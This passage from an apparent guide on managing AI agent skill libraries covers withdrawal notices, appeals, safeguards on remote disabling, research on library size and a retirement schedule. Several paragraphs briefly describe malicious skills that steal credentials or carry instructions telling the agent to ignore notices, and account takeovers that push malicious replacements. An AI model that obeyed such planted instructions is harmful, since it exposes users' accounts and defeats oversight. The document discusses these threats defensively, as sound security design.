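edited_copies: affected if step 1 installs sheetread 2.3.1
reason: sheetread 2.3.1 lets a specially made invoice run
  commands on the computer that reads it
severity: high
replacement: version 1.3, sha256 e2b8d4...
user_action: install version 1.3, or change step 1 to
  sheetread 2.3.2
agent_action: ask
review_by: 2027-03-03
signature: 7d33fa...
```

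The line about edited copies is there because a hash matches only unedited ones. An adopter who has already changed step 1 to install `sheetread` 2.3.2 has a copy with a different hash, but can confirm that it is safe by reading one line.

The `agent_action` field should allow only a few fixed values. With `warn`, the agent mentions the notice and carries on. With `ask`, it stops before the first step, shows the user the reason and the replacement, and continues only if the user agrees. With `block`, which is for confirmed malware, it refuses to load the skill until a person overrides the notice. The agent should not delete the folder in any of these cases, because the user may need the local edits or the evidence.

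The harness should make this check before the model reads the skill, since a malicious skill could include instructions to ignore notices. The model should not treat a notice's free text as instructions, because anyone able to issue a notice could then instruct every agent that received it.

Attackers can keep using credentials stolen through a malicious skill after the skill is removed. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign in which attackers collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens. A notice about such a skill has to tell users to cancel and replace their credentials.

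Until agents support such notices, an organisation can run a daily script that compares its skill folders with a list of withdrawn hashes and harmful addresses. The script will miss some edited copies but takes little work to set up.

### Who may issue a notice, and how to appeal

Owners should be able to withdraw their own versions, and registries should be able to withdraw any version they host. Neither has a good claim to disable a renamed fork, because its maintainer may already have fixed the fault. A notice about the original should therefore only warn a fork's users, unless the fork's hash matches a confirmed malicious version. Researchers can report faults without the power to disable anything. An organisation can apply stricter rules on its own computers.

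An attacker who takes over an owner's account could withdraw the last safe version of a skill and name a malicious one as its replacement. An agent should therefore never install a replacement automatically, even if the withdrawal notice seems urgent.

Appeals are necessary because scanners and staff make mistakes. On ClawHub, publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version and upload a corrected one. If they have lost access to their account, they can use an appeal form. When staff lift a ban, the skills it hid reappear, but the publisher's old access tokens remain cancelled.

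ClawHub can also penalize an account automatically. It checks for signs of abuse every day and warns publishers when those signs reach a certain level. If a later check finds the same level after the deadline in the warning, the registry may apply the penalty without further review. Since a ban hides everything the publisher owns, one mistaken ban can affect the adopters of dozens of skills. It would be safer for a person to confirm any ban on a publisher with many users, and for a different person to decide the appeal.

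A mistake in a remote disabling system could affect far more people. In May 2019 Mozilla let a security certificate expire, and its Firefox browser disabled nearly all users' add-ons because it could no longer confirm that they were genuine. An attacker who controlled a similar system for skills could do this deliberately, or could disable only the skill that a company uses to look for intruders. Several safeguards would limit the damage:

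- Two people have to sign any notice that blocks a skill.
- A blocking notice can name only exact hashes, and it expires unless someone renews it.
- If one day's notices would disable an unusually large number of skills, agents wait for further confirmation.
- Users can override a block, and the agent records who did so.
- Each agent downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which skills anyone uses.

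Designers also have to decide what an agent does when it can't reach the list. If it stops loading skills, an outage stops everyone's work, but if it keeps loading them, an attacker can avoid a block by cutting off the connection. Using the last downloaded list is a reasonable compromise for most skills. The agent could stop loading skills that have access to valuable accounts once that list is more than a few days old.

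### How a growing library affects selection

Most retirements are less urgent. An organisation may want to remove skills that nobody uses or that duplicate others, because a large library makes it harder for an agent to find the right one.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, reports a controlled test of this effect:

| Skills in the library | How often the agent chose correctly |
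|---|---|
| 16 to 32 | 96–98% |
| 64 | 92% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 64% |

Accuracy fell less when the researchers grouped the skills into a hierarchy or added instructions that distinguished similar ones. According to the survey, though, the point where accuracy falls depends on how long the descriptions are and how much the skills overlap.

*Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found an earlier drop, with most of the decline between 1 and 10. Agents seldom picked the wrong skill and more often used none. A user might not notice this, because the agent still attempts the task. The extra skills were random, so a library with three overlapping invoice skills could cause more confusion.

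These results differ too much to support a universal limit on library size. An organisation can instead keep a set of ordinary requests and count how often its agents choose the right skill as the library grows.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, use that term for growth that makes an agent perform worse than it would with no skills. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write skills for itself over 100 rounds of difficult programming tasks. The system kept at most 50 active skills. It retired a skill once it had at least 100 uses and a score of −0.10 or lower:

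```
score = (successes − failures) / uses
```

The share of test tasks the agent solved at the first attempt rose from 25.8% to 58.4%. When Zhang and colleagues allowed skills to be retired after only 20 uses and raised the cut-off to zero, the library shrank to two skills and performance ended 1.9 percentage points below where it began. They call this active harm, but the drop amounts to less than one of the 40 test tasks, so it is safer to conclude that hasty retirement made the library useless.

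The experiment gives weaker evidence about growth itself, because every variation kept a limit on library size. Doubling the limit to 100 skills produced about the same average improvement, though results varied more between runs.

The scoring rule would also be a poor choice for most organisations, because it doesn't compare the agent's results with and without the skill. Suppose a skill raises the success rate on a hard task from 26% to 45%. In 100 uses it has 45 successes and 55 failures, which gives a score of −0.10, so the system would retire a very helpful skill. Collecting 100 uses is also unrealistic for a skill like `invoice-archive`, because it would take more than eight years at one use a month.

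### Tools that prune a library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) proposes a program that maintains a skill library between tasks. The program merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, and adds missing checks. It retires a skill only if agents rarely use it successfully and a duplicate exists. The second condition is sensible because it protects a skill that people need only once a year.

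The benefit to existing agents was small. When Song and colleagues tested seven of them on simulated household tasks with a library of 200 skills, the agents' success rates rose by between 0 and 2.9 points, and five gained 1.12 points or less. Retirement seemed more valuable in the researchers' own agent, which succeeded on 79.5% of tasks with retirement and 73.2% without it. That agent also relied on structured descriptions of what each skill needs and produces, which ordinary SKILL.md files don't have.

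SkillOps also kept its success rate near 80% as the library grew to 2,000 skills. But the researchers had only 229 real skills and filled the larger libraries with deliberately damaged versions of them. The program was designed to handle the types of damage they used, such as duplicates and missing checks. Real libraries probably contain problems that are harder to detect.

*Selm* (2026) reports a small example from spreadsheet tasks. Adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened in the same round, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from marking skills down. The system later excluded three skills from use altogether.

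*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on record-keeping. Its system moves a skill through eight states, from raw experience to archived, with separate states for degraded and deprecated skills. The system keeps the evidence behind each skill and reviews every change before release, and a person can overrule its decisions. In a test, it turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other materials into skills. The only evidence on retirement is one example that passed through all eight states. The states are a useful way to label skills, but the researchers didn't measure whether using them improved agents' work.

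### A retirement schedule

These studies support removing duplicates and persistently failing skills, but not quick automatic deletion. An organisation can get much of the benefit by giving every skill an owner and an expiry date:

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill joins the library | Record an owner, a deputy and an expiry date | The person who adds it |
| One month before expiry | Re-test the skill, then renew, repair, merge or retire it | The owner |
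| Expiry without renewal | Move the skill out of every folder where agents look for it, and tell its users | The library manager |
| Three months later | Archive it with the reason, the last test result and any replacement | The library manager |
| Two years after archiving | Delete it, unless another skill or a record-keeping rule requires it | The library manager |
| Any report of serious harm | Block it the same day | The security team |

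A term of six months suits skills that install packages, use accounts or can delete files, and twelve months is enough for plain text. These intervals are a judgement, since none of the studies compared different schedules. They make the workload predictable, so a library of 120 skills, with half on each term, needs 180 reviews a year, or 15 a month. If the owners can't manage that many, the library is too large for them to maintain.

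People who miss the skill have three months between expiry and archiving to complain, and the manager can restore it by moving the folder back. Before removing a skill, the manager should search the rest of the library for references to it. If the manager removes `invoice-archive`, `csv-cleanup` may have to stay because other skills use it.

Before retiring a skill, the owner needs a re-test showing that the model can do the job without it, not just that the skill no longer improves results. In tests with four models, *Beyond Gain* found that retiring skills based only on near-zero improvement would remove more than half of the skills for tasks that the model failed with or without the skill.

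Some skills need an exception to the schedule. A skill for preparing annual accounts will look unused for eleven months, so its owner should review it shortly before the accounts are due. Instructions for restoring a backup may go unused for years, so the owner should rehearse them instead of counting uses. Legal or financial rules may require the organisation to keep an old procedure after agents stop using it. Each exception should have a named approver and an end date, or it will become permanent.

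The manager should never reuse a retired skill's name for another skill. Old notes and lock records will still refer to `invoice-archive`, and anyone who follows them should find the reason it was retired instead of a new skill.
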